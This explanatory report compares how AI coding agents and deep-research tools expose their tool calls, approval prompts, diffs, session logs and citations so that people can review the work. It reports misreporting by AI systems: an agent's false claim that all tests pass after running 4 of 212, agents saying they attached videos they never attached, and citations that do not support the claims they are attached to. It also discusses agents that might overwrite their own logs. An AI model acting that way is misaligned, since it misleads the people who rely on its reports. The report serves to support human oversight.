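Cursor made an exception for MCP Apps, which are small interfaces, such as forms or charts, that an outside tool places in the chat. These also disappeared under "Worked for" when a turn ended. Staff called this unintended and announced a fix for version 3.27, and a user confirmed that it worked. Ordinary tool calls were still folded after the fix.

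### Defaults in Grok Build

Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor, now called Grok Build, keeps the harness that made it popular. The company told users that the editor and their agent sessions would work as before. Faisal describes a rewritten Agents Window, in open beta since 30 November, as faster and using less memory, and mentions no change to the density levels.

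Cursor staff have said that the Agents Window groups steps densely by default and shows the detail on a click, without naming the density level. A user who wants to see edits and commands inline has to choose Detailed, and may also need to turn off "Collapse Auto-Run Commands" to see the output. Even after both changes, Cursor groups reads, searches and MCP calls under "Explored N tools" and collapses each finished turn when the user sends the next prompt.

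## VS Code with GitHub Copilot: grouped tool calls and approval prompts

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is Microsoft's code editor, and GitHub Copilot adds a coding agent that works in a chat beside the code. By default, VS Code collapses finished tool calls, much as Claude Code and Cursor do. But it also asks for approval before many actions, and the approval prompt can show more about a call than stays visible in the chat afterwards.

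VS Code users can choose between several harnesses, and the choice affects what they can review. New sessions use the Copilot harness, which runs separately from the editor window. The older Local harness runs inside VS Code, and Microsoft will remove it in February 2027, according to its *Choose an agent harness*. Users can also run Anthropic's harness, called Claude, or OpenAI's, called Codex.

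### What the chat shows

Version 1.145, released on 4 November 2026, added an experimental View Mode menu with three choices. Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Microsoft's notes, lists them:

- Compact, the default, previews tool calls while they run, then folds each finished group into a summary row.
- Conversation puts reasoning and tool calls into collapsed sections between the agent's messages.
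- Verbose keeps the tool calls expanded and lets a group run to its full length.

In Compact, the shop owner might catch `backup/import.yaml` in the preview, but would have to click to find it after the group finished. In Conversation, the remark about UTC would stay on the screen because it is an ordinary message, while the settings file and the 208 deselected tests would be collapsed. Verbose would show all three. It also seems to show file reads ungrouped, as rsb wanted from Cursor, where even the most detailed setting groups them. Verbose takes up more space, since an expanded call includes its output as well as its inputs.

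An older experimental setting, `chat.agent.thinking.collapsedTools`, controls whether tool calls get rows of their own. Microsoft's *AI settings reference* gives `always` as the default.

| Value | Calls accompanied by reasoning | Calls without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| `off` | Separate | Separate |
| `withThinking` | Grouped with the reasoning | Separate |
| `always` | Grouped | Grouped |

When calls and reasoning share one block, a user who opens it can read why the agent opened a file next to the call itself, which helps when the agent chose the wrong file. But a user who only wants the paths has to find them among paragraphs of reasoning. ctoth had this problem with Claude Code's old verbose mode, where a screen reader spoke everything. A user who never reads reasoning also has no reason to open the block.

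With `withThinking`, the display also depends on the model. The same file read goes into a block if the model produces reasoning before it, and gets its own row otherwise. Users therefore can't infer much about what the agent did from a missing row.

The `chat.agent.thinkingStyle` setting controls how the agent's reasoning is displayed. By default, the reasoning appears in a fixed-height panel that scrolls as new text arrives. With the value `collapsed`, reasoning and grouped calls can have separate sections, which avoids some of the mixing but leaves both sections closed.

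For checking, `off` looks like the best compromise because it comes closest to named rows without printing every result. But Microsoft doesn't explain how `off` interacts with the newer View Mode, and the early-December version of its *Use tools with agents* still describes only `collapsedTools`. Microsoft's *Debugging agent work* notes that VS Code and Copilot Chat are open source, so users can read the code to see how the two interact.

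Terminal commands have had a separate setting, `chat.tools.terminal.simpleCollapsible`. CoCalc, an online computing platform, says in its notes on VS Code that the setting puts terminal calls in collapsible sections to "reduce visual noise". Microsoft's settings reference doesn't list it, but does list `chat.tools.terminal.outputLocation`, which sends command output to the chat (the default) or to the terminal panel. In Local sessions, the user clicks Show Output beside a command to read its output in the chat. These terminal controls don't apply to the Copilot harness's own command tool, whose output users inspect in the conversation.

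By default, VS Code opens each subagent in its own editor tab instead of showing its full activity in the main chat. This keeps the chat short, but a user looking for the wrong settings file may have to search several tabs.

### What an approval prompt shows

An approval prompt shows the user one call before it runs. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes the Copilot harness's prompts for commands, web pages and files. Each prompt shows the command, site or path, and the default answer is Allow Once. A menu offers broader approval, such as for every command that begins with `npm run build`, or for a whole folder instead of one file. This approval can apply for the session or permanently.

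Suppose VS Code asks the shop owner to approve `pytest -k parse_date`. An experienced owner could see from the prompt that this won't run the whole test suite, though the row in the chat may later fold away. The prompt can't show "208 deselected", because the tests haven't run yet. And if the owner had already allowed every command starting with `pytest`, this one would run without a prompt.

rsb's accident with the system Python is a better case for prompts. `pip install pytest` is not a read-only command, so with the default settings VS Code should ask before running it, which is when rsb could still have prevented the damage. The command in the prompt might have been enough of a warning.

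It is less clear whether users must expand the approval prompt to see a call's inputs, because Microsoft changed its instructions. A mid-November version of Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* told users to expand the prompt and review the inputs before allowing the call. The December version tells them to review the inputs and the command, file or destination, but doesn't mention expanding the prompt. It also doesn't indicate whether the prompt changed or only the description.

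The click to see a call's arguments matters most for MCP tools. A tool's name may show that it deletes a customer's record, but the user needs the arguments to know which customer. Claude Code refuses some approvals when the user can't read the whole call, whereas Microsoft's documentation relies on users to review the parameters carefully.

Terminal prompts also show a risk badge by default, with an AI model rating the command as safe, needing caution or needing careful review. This experimental badge may help when the user can't interpret a long command, but many errors aren't dangerous, so the badge won't flag them. For example, `pytest -k parse_date` deserves a "safe" badge, even though the agent relied on it to claim, falsely, that all tests pass.

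The Local harness also asks the user for approval when the agent fetches a web page, once before contacting the site and again before the agent reads the response. This is partly to guard against prompt injection, or instructions hidden in outside content to manipulate the agent. The second approval lets the user check a tool result before the model acts on it. For Copilot sessions, Microsoft describes only approval of the site.

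Local prompts can also let users edit a tool's arguments before it runs. In Copilot sessions, command prompts and general tool prompts are read-only, so the user has to select Skip and tell the agent what to change. The shop owner could do that with the narrow test command, but it would take another message.

### Calls that run without a prompt

In GitHub (2026)'s notes on VS Code's March releases, the permission levels were Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. By December, the Copilot harness had different names and an extra level:

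- Manual permissions, the default, follow the user's approval settings and ask about everything those settings don't cover.
- Assisted permissions have a language model judge each call, and the user is asked only about calls it doesn't approve.
- Allow all runs every call without asking.

Autopilot is now a separate mode. It approves all tools, retries after errors and answers questions that would otherwise hold up the agent.

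VS Code still shows an automatically approved call in the chat and folds it like any other, but the agent no longer waits for approval with the full command on the screen. Microsoft advises people to review the results of automatic calls too, which in Compact means opening the summary row.

Like the risk badge, assisted permissions screen calls for risk and can miss signs that the agent has misunderstood the task. A judge that looks for risky calls would probably approve reading an old settings file inside the project, because the read harms nothing. People may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, but the remaining prompts will mostly be about dangerous calls.

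Even with Manual permissions, users can't rely on approval prompts to see what the agent reads, because the Copilot harness can approve read-only commands before it applies the user's rules. A shop owner who added a rule requiring approval for `cat` might still get no prompt for `cat backup/import.yaml`. This avoids interruptions, but it leaves the folded chat as the main place to notice that the agent read the wrong file.

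In the Agents window, VS Code's screen for managing several agents, users can choose to run a session in a worktree, a separate working copy of the project. These sessions always use Allow all, so they show no approval prompts. The separate copy protects the user's own files from the agent's edits, but the agent can still change the system Python by running `pip`.

Microsoft also changed its description of how agents send messages to other sessions. In mid-November, it said an agent always needed confirmation. By early December, it said this depended on the permissions in force. Such a message can start new work, so with Allow all the user may first learn of it from a row in the chat.

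### Diffs and the working set

VS Code has more places to review edits than to review reads. It added diffs inside the chat in April (GitHub, 2026). In the editor, the working set lists the files with edits awaiting review, and the user can keep or undo a single change, all the changes in a file, or every change. The working set was already available in the Local harness when version 1.144 added it to the Copilot harness on 28 October.

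Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that the agent's edits are already saved on disk, so tests run against them before the user has reviewed anything. The Keep button only clears the "pending" mark. Microsoft's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* recommends accepting all changes at once when the user trusts the output. This is quick, but it means an empty list of pending edits doesn't prove that anyone read them.

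The working set tracks only edits made with supported editing tools. If the agent changes `importer/dates.py` with a script or a terminal command, the change doesn't appear there, and a user could resolve every listed edit without seeing it. Microsoft recommends checking VS Code's Source Control view, which uses git to find changed and new files regardless of how the agent changed them.

Undoing work has similar limits. VS Code can restore a checkpoint, a snapshot taken before a request, but this restores only the affected project files and the chat, so packages installed in the system Python would remain.

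Sessions with the Claude or Codex harness have diffs but no working set. In the Agents window, users can mark files as reviewed in the Changes view. A mark clears if anyone edits the file again, so after a follow-up request users can tell which files need a second look. For Copilot's cloud agent, users review the diff of a pull request, a proposed set of changes on GitHub.

### The debug log

The Agent Debug Logs panel has the fullest record. Microsoft introduced it as the Agent Debug panel in *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026). Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Updates Boost AI Agents, Terminal Control and Copilot Workflow* (2026) reported that version 1.116, in April, added earlier sessions to the panel and saved the logs on the user's disk.

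The panel lists events in order and shows the time, type and a short summary of each. Users can filter the list to tool calls or errors and open a call to read its input and output. A summary view gives totals for calls, errors, tokens and time, and a flow chart shows how subagents worked together. For a long run, filtering to tool calls is probably the fastest way to look for one wrong file.

But the user has to turn the log on. Microsoft's *Debug chat interactions* warns that the log doesn't capture activity from before it was turned on, so someone who becomes suspicious the next day may have no log. They can still reopen the chat and expand its saved tool calls. The panel can also pass the log to a model, which answers questions about it. This saves reading, but the user then has to check that model's answers too.

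The following table applies these surfaces to the shop owner's three faults and rsb's accident.

| Surface | Outdated settings file | 4 of 212 tests run | UTC assumed | Packages in the system Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Only if the read needs approval | The `-k` option, but not the result | No | The install command |
| Chat with calls expanded | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the agent's message | Yes |
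| Diffs and working set | Only the date format that resulted | No | Only as a missing conversion | No |
| Debug log, if switched on | Yes | Yes | Only if the user opens the model's responses | Yes |

These faults are hardest to catch in the view with the keep and undo buttons. That view is still the right place to catch a badly written line, but a user who reviews only there will miss most of what went wrong.

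### Copying only the answer

Developers can also leave out the agent's steps when they share its work. VS Code could already copy a whole conversation or one response, including the reasoning and tool calls. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.114* (2026), released on 1 April, added Copy Final Response, which copies only the last section of text, after all the tool calls.

The command is convenient for a chat message or a pull request description, where 12 tool calls would be too long to include. But a colleague who receives the shop owner's copied text sees only "Fixed the date parsing in the importer. All tests pass." The text omits the remark about UTC because it came between two calls, and it has no rows to expand. Adding `pytest -k parse_date` and "4 passed, 208 deselected" would take two lines, but the owner would have to know that they matter and copy them separately.

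## Devin and other background agents: session logs and replay

Usually nobody sees a background agent's tool calls as they happen. The work arrives as a pull request, with a diff and often a description that the agent wrote. On many teams, the person who has to approve the pull request isn't the one who gave the agent the task.

Suppose the shop owner hands the date-parsing task to such an agent in the evening, and it makes the same 12 calls. By morning it has opened a pull request that changes two files, with the description "Fixed the date parsing in the importer. All tests pass." The owner wasn't there to write "wrong settings file" after the fifth call. The agent may not have asked for approval either. Cursor's cloud agents, for example, run every terminal command without asking, according to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*. The owner needs the session log to find out what happened.

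### Devin's session view

Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, has its own remote machine with a command line, a code editor and a browser. According to Cognition's *Devin session tools*, a Progress tab shows the shell commands, code edits and browser activity in one view, and users can click a step in the session to see its details.

The command history is the most useful part for a reviewer. It lists every command Devin ran, with a preview of the output, and the user can copy either. The progress updates describe sub-tasks in ordinary language and link to the commands behind them. Clicking a command moves the session view to that point in time and greys out the later commands. The user replays a session this way, by stepping through a stored record without rerunning anything.

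The position in time matters because the shop owner's agent ran pytest, edited two files, and then ran pytest again. An owner who opened the first run would see a result for code that has since changed. At that point the second run would be grey in the history, a hint to keep going. The owner would find "4 passed, 208 deselected" beside the second run.

The settings file may be harder to find. If Devin opened it with `cat backup/import.yaml`, the path is in the command history. A file that Devin opened another way might take more searching, because Cognition doesn't list file reads among the things the Progress tab collects.

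The editor is a version of VS Code that runs in the web page with the project loaded. Users can watch Devin's edits as it makes them, or stop the session, take over the machine and run their own commands. The shop owner could run all 212 tests there without any setup. The browser tab shows Devin's browser and desktop, and Devin can send back screenshots and videos as proof of testing. These show only what the agent chose to record. If the code swapped the day and month, a video of an order dated 5 May arriving in the shop's system would still look correct, because both numbers are 5.

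Users can also ask about the session in a side chat while Devin continues working. The side chat has the session's context up to that point and can search the code, but can't change anything. For example, asking "Where did you get the date format?" leads the user to the settings file faster than reading the log. A model generates the answer, though, so the user should still open the step it names to check it.

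Since November 2026, Devin sessions have started with the workspace closed, and its tabs no longer open by themselves as Devin works (Cognition, 2026). A narrow rail beside the chat lists what the session has produced, such as pull requests, changes and previews. Like Claude Code and Cursor, Devin now hides more of the work until the user clicks. This matters less in Devin, because someone reviewing a finished run would search for particular steps anyway. Search also improved that month and now matches events that contain the query's words in any order, so searching for "pytest passed" could bring up the test result directly.

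### What the other products keep

GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, which is separate from the agent inside VS Code, runs on a temporary machine. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes a log that shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used to understand the project, change it and validate the result. Since March the log has also included the output of the project's setup steps, as GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026) announced. That output can explain a strange test result, for instance if a package failed to install before the agent began.

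Cursor stores its cloud agents' prompts, responses and tool calls, along with encrypted copies of the machine's disk. It also emphasizes demonstrations more than the others do. Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* presents videos, screenshots and logs as a way to validate the work before opening the diff. However, a thread on Cursor's forum, *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, includes a report of agents that wrote that they had recorded a video but never attached it, or that linked to files that didn't open.

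Claude Code on the web keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers and shows the changes in a panel beside it. OpenAI's Codex can also run tasks in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's machines. According to *Codex CLI Cloud Delegation Workflows* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI destroys the container after the task, so a reviewer can't inspect it later to see which packages the agent had installed.

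| Product | How long the log lasts | Who can open it | Route between code and log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Cognition's guide to the session tools gives no period | Depends on the session's sharing setting; administrators choose the default | Session link in the pull request description, unless an administrator turns it off |
| Copilot's cloud agent | The life of the account | By default, anyone with access to the repository | Link in every commit message |
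| Cursor's cloud agents | Indefinitely, or 90 days if the team chooses that | Through Cursor's diagnostic tools, the user and team administrators | Screenshots, videos and log references on the pull request |
| Claude Code on the web | Depends on the type of account | The user, and people who receive a shared link | The session shows its pull request |

Copilot's arrangement is the best of these for a colleague who reviews the code. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) says that each of the agent's commits (saved sets of changes in git) carries a permanent link to the full log. Someone who wonders two years later why the importer reads dates month first can start from that link. Microsoft says it keeps the sessions for the life of the account, and users can archive them but not delete them.

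With Cursor, a reviewer who can't open a run's log may have to ask the person who started the run, which makes the log of little use for code review, however long it is kept. Cursor's *Capabilities* describes a diagnostic tool that lets team administrators fetch transcripts of their colleagues' runs, for repositories they can already access, while other users can fetch only their own. In the spring 2026 forum thread *Unable to share cloud sessions chats*, the user grallm learned that there was no way to share a cloud session.

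These links open a session, or at best the session behind one commit, so the reviewer has to search it for the step that wrote a particular line.

It is hard to tell how long Anthropic keeps a cloud session. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data usage* gives 30 days for personal accounts, or five years if the user lets Anthropic train models on the data. The standard period for companies is also 30 days. But according to Anthropic's privacy centre, commercial products that let people save and continue their work keep coding sessions in the product. Companies on the Enterprise plan can set their own retention period, but it doesn't apply to features that run Claude Code in the cloud. A team that expects to need a log next year is therefore safer saving a copy now. Some of GitHub's largest customers can export prompts, responses and tool calls automatically, according to GitHub's *Copilot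 agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026).

### Replay is not a second run

If the log is gone, giving the agent the same request again produces a new run instead of replaying the old one. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting traces from tampering, treats a run as the outcome of an agent, an environment, a task and some randomness. Repeating the prompt keeps only the task the same.

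The randomness arises because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one partly by chance. If the agent searches for "dayfirst" instead of "date_format", it gets a different list of files, opens a different one first, and may never see the outdated settings. The environment also changes as colleagues add commits and packages get new versions, and the company may have updated the model.

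A second run could therefore find `config/import.yaml` and write the correct format. The owner would learn that a better answer exists, but not why the first agent missed it. The same patch can also come from very different runs, as Zeng and colleagues point out. If the second agent produces an identical diff after running all 212 tests, the match is not evidence that the first agent ran them.

The owner can rerun the tests without an agent to see whether the code passes now, which is usually more important than whether the agent reported the results accurately. Many projects run tests automatically for each pull request, a practice called continuous integration. Cursor's and Anthropic's cloud agents can respond to a failed check by pushing another fix, and Cursor's stop after 10 such follow-ups on one pull request. Because a check may pass only after several attempts, a reviewer has reason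 to check the diff for tests that the agent loosened or deleted.

### Reviewing the pull request the next morning

The shop owner now has the pull request and the log. The times below are rough guesses for a 12-call run and would be higher for longer runs.

The reviewer starts with the original request, which takes less than a minute to read, to check whether the agent solved a different problem. The pull request's description can hide this by restating the task in the agent's words. Here the request was only to fix the date parsing. It didn't give the suppliers' date format, so the agent must have found one somewhere.

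Reading the diff for two files takes perhaps five minutes. The diff is the best place to catch badly written code, and it also shows the month-first date format, though only a reader who knows that format is wrong will notice the error. The version on the pull request is the better one to review, because a product's own diff view can be incomplete. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* warns that, before a push, the list of changed files leaves out changes made by commands the agent ran, such as an automatic formatter. After a push, it leaves out anything the agent has changed since.

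Next the owner looks for the last test command and its output. With Devin's command history this should take under a minute. With Copilot, the owner can print the log in a terminal and search it for "pytest". GitHub's *Track Copilot sessions* gives the command, which in this case would be something like:

```
gh agent-task view --repo shop/importer 123 --log
```

This catches the false claim about the tests, and it would also reveal whether an agent edited the code after its last test. An owner who only wants to know whether the tests pass can skip the log and run them all. The log also shows that the `-k parse_date` option led to the false claim, so the owner can ask for the full suite next time.

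The fourth step is to open the log steps behind any change that looks surprising. This may take several minutes per change, because the changed line doesn't link to the step that produced it. Searching the log for the format string or for "date_format" should lead to the read of `backup/import.yaml`. It won't lead to the UTC assumption, because the missing time-zone conversion left no odd line to search from. To catch that, the owner has to read the messages between the calls, which takes a minute in this run and much longer in a run with 200 calls.

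Last, the owner can check for actions that don't show up in the diff. They can skip the reads and look through the commands and MCP calls for installed packages, deleted data, uploads, and messages to other people. An accident like rsb's with the system Python is less dangerous here because the agent had its own machine. But if the agent installed a package by hand and never added it to the project's list of requirements, the tests will pass on that machine and fail on any machine without it. Continuous integration would probably catch the missing package, but it wouldn't catch an agent deleting a customer's record through an MCP tool.

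Reviewers also need to know what the agent failed to do. When a Cursor cloud agent can't log in to an MCP server, Cursor skips that server's tools and the run continues. If the suppliers' file format was described in a document system that the agent reached through MCP, the agent would have had to work without that description, and neither the diff nor the tests would show this. Cursor records the failed login as an event on the run's dashboard, where a reviewer can find it in seconds.

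If the user turns on automatic fixes, Claude Code's cloud agent may reply to reviewers' comments on GitHub from the user's own account, with each reply labeled as written by Claude Code. Anthropic warns that such a reply can trigger other automation, and in some projects a comment is enough to deploy software.

All five steps take the owner perhaps 15 minutes, which is a lot for a fix to two files. It would take experiments to show whether reviewers who read traces find more bugs. For a routine change, stopping after the test output seems reasonable. The last step is worth the time when the agent had passwords, open internet access or tools that could change something outside the project. Cursor's cloud agents have internet access by default.

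A model can help reviewers search the log faster. GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026) describes a tool that loads a pull request's session log into the chat, so that the reviewer can ask what changed, what the agent validated and why. This suits questions about a specific step, such as "which test command ran last?", but the answer to "did everything pass?" might just repeat the agent's own claim.

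### Gaps in the record

Long runs, unlike the 12-call example, can approach the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. The harness then replaces the earlier messages with a summary, a step called compaction. This can hurt the work, because an assumption made at step 8 may be left out of the summary, and the agent then can't correct it or mention it in the closing report.

Compaction can also remove steps from the copy that the reviewer reads. When Claude Code users pull a cloud session into their terminal, the terminal doesn't receive the earlier messages that the harness has summarised. The originals remain in the cloud session, where users can scroll up to them, so the web page is better for review even if the terminal is more comfortable.

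Other records are short by design. VS Code keeps a small local database of past sessions so that users can search them. According to Microsoft's *Query session history with chronicle*, it stores up to 1,000 characters of each user message, up to 5,000 of each response, and the paths of files that the agent read or edited. The page doesn't list tool results, so the shop owner could find `backup/import.yaml` in the database but probably not "208 deselected". A reviewer can use the database to find the right session but then has to open that session's full log.

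Subagents' work is easy to miss because it is often recorded apart from the main session. When Claude Code runs locally, it saves each subagent's log as a separate file in a folder beside the main session's log, as Pearce shows in *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*. If a subagent had opened the outdated settings and reported only "the format is month-first", a search of the main file would find that sentence but not the path to the settings. Devin lists child sessions under the session that started them, and a switch in the sidebar can keep them hidden until the user expands the parent. Cursor's diagnostic tool fetches transcripts with tool calls "when available", so a complete log isn't guaranteed.

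The log can also remain after the machine is gone. Anthropic reclaims a cloud session's machine after a period of inactivity. Reopening the session restores the conversation, but any commands and subagents that were still running have stopped, and the user has to ask Claude to continue them. Cursor deletes its disk copies after 90 days without use, but the conversation can stay indefinitely. Once the disk copy is deleted, the owner can still read that the agent installed a package but can't check which version unless the logged output includes it.

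### Histories rebuilt from local files

Agents that run on the user's computer also leave logs, which are often more complete than the display. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, Claude Code saves each session locally as the user works. It deletes these plain-text files after 30 days by default, but users can change the period with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting. The logs are meant for software and are unpleasant to read directly.

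Several tools make session logs readable. The open-source program claude-devtools reads the log files and shows the tool calls with their results. Entire, a tool from a start-up of the same name, saves sessions alongside the git commits they led to. This gives local work a link between commit and session, similar to the one Copilot's cloud agent puts in its commits.

In *Making Claude Code sessions shareable*, balajmarius describes looking for a way to give colleagues a link to a session. Pasting the session into a shared text file would technically preserve everything, balajmarius wrote, but nobody would want to scroll through it. The pasted text may actually leave out some details, because the sample in the post includes the row "Read 1 file (ctrl+o to expand)", which readers can't expand in a text file.

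Companies can keep local sessions for much longer than developers do. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default retention period of six years for local session transcripts that organisations collect through the Compliance API, its audit service. An auditor could still find the outdated settings file long after the developer's own copy was gone.

### Altered logs

Anyone who can write to a plain-text log can also change it. A contractor might delete a failed test run before handing over the record, or an agent with access to the log's folder might overwrite its own log. GitHub shows a "Verified" badge on commits from Copilot's and Cursor's cloud agents, but the signature behind the badge protects only the commit. For Copilot, that includes the link in the commit message but not the log it links to.

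The usual defence is to have a trusted program sign the entries, or chain them by including in each one a mathematical fingerprint of those before it. Changing an old entry then breaks the chain. Zeng and colleagues recommend this defence wherever possible. TrajMark is for cases where only an unsigned list of visible actions survives.

TrajMark makes edits to an agent's log detectable by adding actions to the run. A program around the agent holds a secret key and divides the run into segments. After certain segments, it inserts a harmless read-only action, called a seal, and uses the key and the segment's content to choose which of 12 kinds to insert. Someone with the same key can later repeat the calculation. If an editor has removed a test run from the segment, the calculation should give a different seal from the one in the log. If all 12 kinds are equally likely, an altered segment could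 still match one seal by chance about one time in twelve, so TrajMark adds further seals over pairs of segments and over the end of the run.

A second layer identifies which deployment of the agent produced a set of traces. It varies how the agent reads some files, for example by having it read a section rather than the whole file, without adding any actions.

Zeng and colleagues tested TrajMark with three agent frameworks and three models. It detected 95.5% to 100% of edits made at a single eligible position, depending on the combination of framework and model. When they corrupted single actions at random, it traced 95.8% of the eligible changes to the right region of the log, though not to the exact action. The agents solved 26.9% of their tasks on the first attempt with the marks and 26.3% without, so the extra reads did not visibly hurt performance.

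TrajMark checks only the order and type of important actions, such as fixes and test runs, and the names of the files they targeted. It doesn't protect full commands, their output, or the names of files that the agent only read. A forger could change "4 passed, 208 deselected" to "212 passed", remove `-k parse_date` from the command and replace `backup/import.yaml` with `config/import.yaml`, and TrajMark would not detect the changes. It would be more likely to detect the forgery if the forger deleted the whole test run.

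It also assumes that whoever runs the agent is honest, because anyone with the key can produce valid marks. An alarm doesn't prove tampering, since a wrong key or an ordinary software failure can also set one off. For the shop owner, opening the log on the provider's own site is simpler and probably safer than relying on a copy pasted into the pull request.

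## Deep-research tools: activity panels, sources and citations

A deep-research tool is an agent that searches the web for several minutes and then writes a report with citations. To check the report, a reader has to follow a sentence's citation and see whether the source supports it, because there is no earlier version to diff against and no test suite to run.

Checking a research report is easier than checking code in one respect, because a citation is next to the sentence it belongs to, while a changed line of code usually has no link to the step that produced it. But a citation looks the same whether the agent read the page or only saw an excerpt in its search results.

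### What the products show and keep

OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, describes the fullest record. The tool proposes a research plan that the user can edit, then shows its progress as it works. The user can interrupt to change the focus or the permitted sources. The finished report opens in a full-screen view with a table of contents, a section for the sources used, and a history of the research activity. When OpenAI introduced this view, MacRumors (2026) reported that citations were listed in a right-hand column that readers could expand.

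Deleting the chat also deletes the report. Users can download a copy as Markdown, Word or PDF, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the download includes the activity history. A colleague who receives the PDF may therefore get only the text and its links.

Gemini also starts with an editable plan. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* says a report usually takes 5 to 10 minutes and users can leave the chat while they wait, but it doesn't describe what the screen shows during that time. Cottrill Research's *Assessing Gemini Deep Research With 2.5 Pro* noted that an earlier version displayed its thinking, including the research focus and key search terms. Google explains how to reopen, share and export a finished report, but doesn't mention a stored record of the steps.

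Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* promises "easy-to-check citations" but doesn't describe an activity panel, a history or a plan for the user to approve. Perplexity's *What is Research mode?* says that the tool runs dozens of searches and reads hundreds of sources, but doesn't explain how it displays them. That description may be out of date, since Perplexity's *Features* lists a redesigned interface for the research tool.

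| Product | Before and during the run | With the finished report |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Editable plan, live progress, option to interrupt | Citations, sources used and activity history, until the user deletes the chat |
| Gemini | Editable plan | The report, which users can find later only if the Keep Activity setting is on |
| Claude | Nothing described | Citations |
| Perplexity | Nothing described | The report, which users can export as a PDF, a document or a Perplexity web page |

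The table is based on the companies' help pages, so it may leave out some of what the products show. An approved plan can't replace a history of the agent's work, because it shows what the agent intended to look for, not what it found.

### Found, read and supporting

Suppose the shop owner asks a deep-research tool whether to offer free returns, and the report includes the sentence "Free returns raise online sales by 25%", with a link to a trade magazine. The linked article describes a trial at one clothing shop, where regular customers spent 25% more in the six months after returns became free. Further down, the article adds that new customers spent no more than before.

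A display could give evidence that the agent found this article, that the agent read it, or that the article supports the sentence citing it.

| Claim | Where the owner can check it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found the article | The source list and the link | Whether the agent opened it |
| The agent read the article | The activity history, if it separates opened pages from search results | How much of the text reached the model |
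| The article supports the sentence | Only the article itself | Whether other sources disagree |

The sentence here is wrong because it turns a result about one shop's regular customers into a general rule, even though the link works, the article is relevant and the figure is in it. An owner who searched the article for "25%" would find the number and might stop checking.

The agent may have stopped there too, if its search results contained an excerpt with the figure. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures how often two models with web search opened the pages they cited, across 65 reports from each. OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened 95 of 496 cited documents, or 19%, and otherwise worked from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458, about 2%. Each model opened no pages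 in about two thirds of its reports.

These were models with a search tool, not the research modes of ChatGPT or Claude. The count for Sonnet 5 covers only explicit requests for a full page, so the model may have seen parts of other pages in its search results. Still, a reader can't assume that an agent has read everything in its source list.

Some search tools return page text with their results, so an agent can read much of a page without opening it. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.4 received up to 10,000 characters of page text with each result. It received a median of 12 documents per question and cited six. A reader of the answer can't tell whether the other six were useless, repeated the same facts or contradicted them.

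A tool can also find many pages and cite poor ones. In an early test of Perplexity's research mode, a writer for United Nations University restricted the search to scholarly papers. The tool scanned 120 academic websites and cited eight sources, none of them relevant.

### From dead links to overstated findings

The simplest failure is a link that doesn't open. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from reports that other researchers had collected on 100 research questions. They requested each address and, if it failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If there was no copy, they counted the address as probably never having existed.

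Of 4,121 links from OpenAI's deep research, 10.1% failed and 3.5% had probably never existed. Of 11,309 links from Gemini Deep Research running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 18.5% failed and 13.3% had probably never existed. The share of invented links is an estimate because the web archive used to check them misses some real pages. In an example from *ReportBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro supported a sentence about counting bus passengers in video frames with a link that did not work.

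Software can check for dead links, so readers shouldn't have to. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers, the share of confirmed broken links fell below 1%.

Software can check whether a link works more easily than whether the linked page supports the sentence citing it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Cited but Not Verified*, using reports by 14 models on 130 research questions. They checked whether each cited link worked, then had a model judge whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. GPT-5.4 scored 100% for working links and 93.7% for relevance, but only 47.7% for factual support. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score for factual support, 76.8%.

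Part of that gap may come from the method. If a passage had one citation at the end, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to support. They also failed any sentence the judge was uncertain about. Even so, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence for the sentence that cites it.

Longer runs made citations less reliable in an experiment by Onweller and colleagues. When they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92%. Users who take a long list of searches in an activity panel as a sign of thorough work might therefore trust the report too much.

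In *DeepTRACE*, the most detailed audit of the commercial products, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to each product through its website, 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts in various fields. They split the answers into statements and used a model to compare each statement with the full text of every listed source. The results date from August 2025.

| Research mode | Citations whose source supports the statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Listed sources never cited |
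|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 79.1% | 12.5% | 0% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 74.6% | 66.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 32.6% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% | 14.5% |

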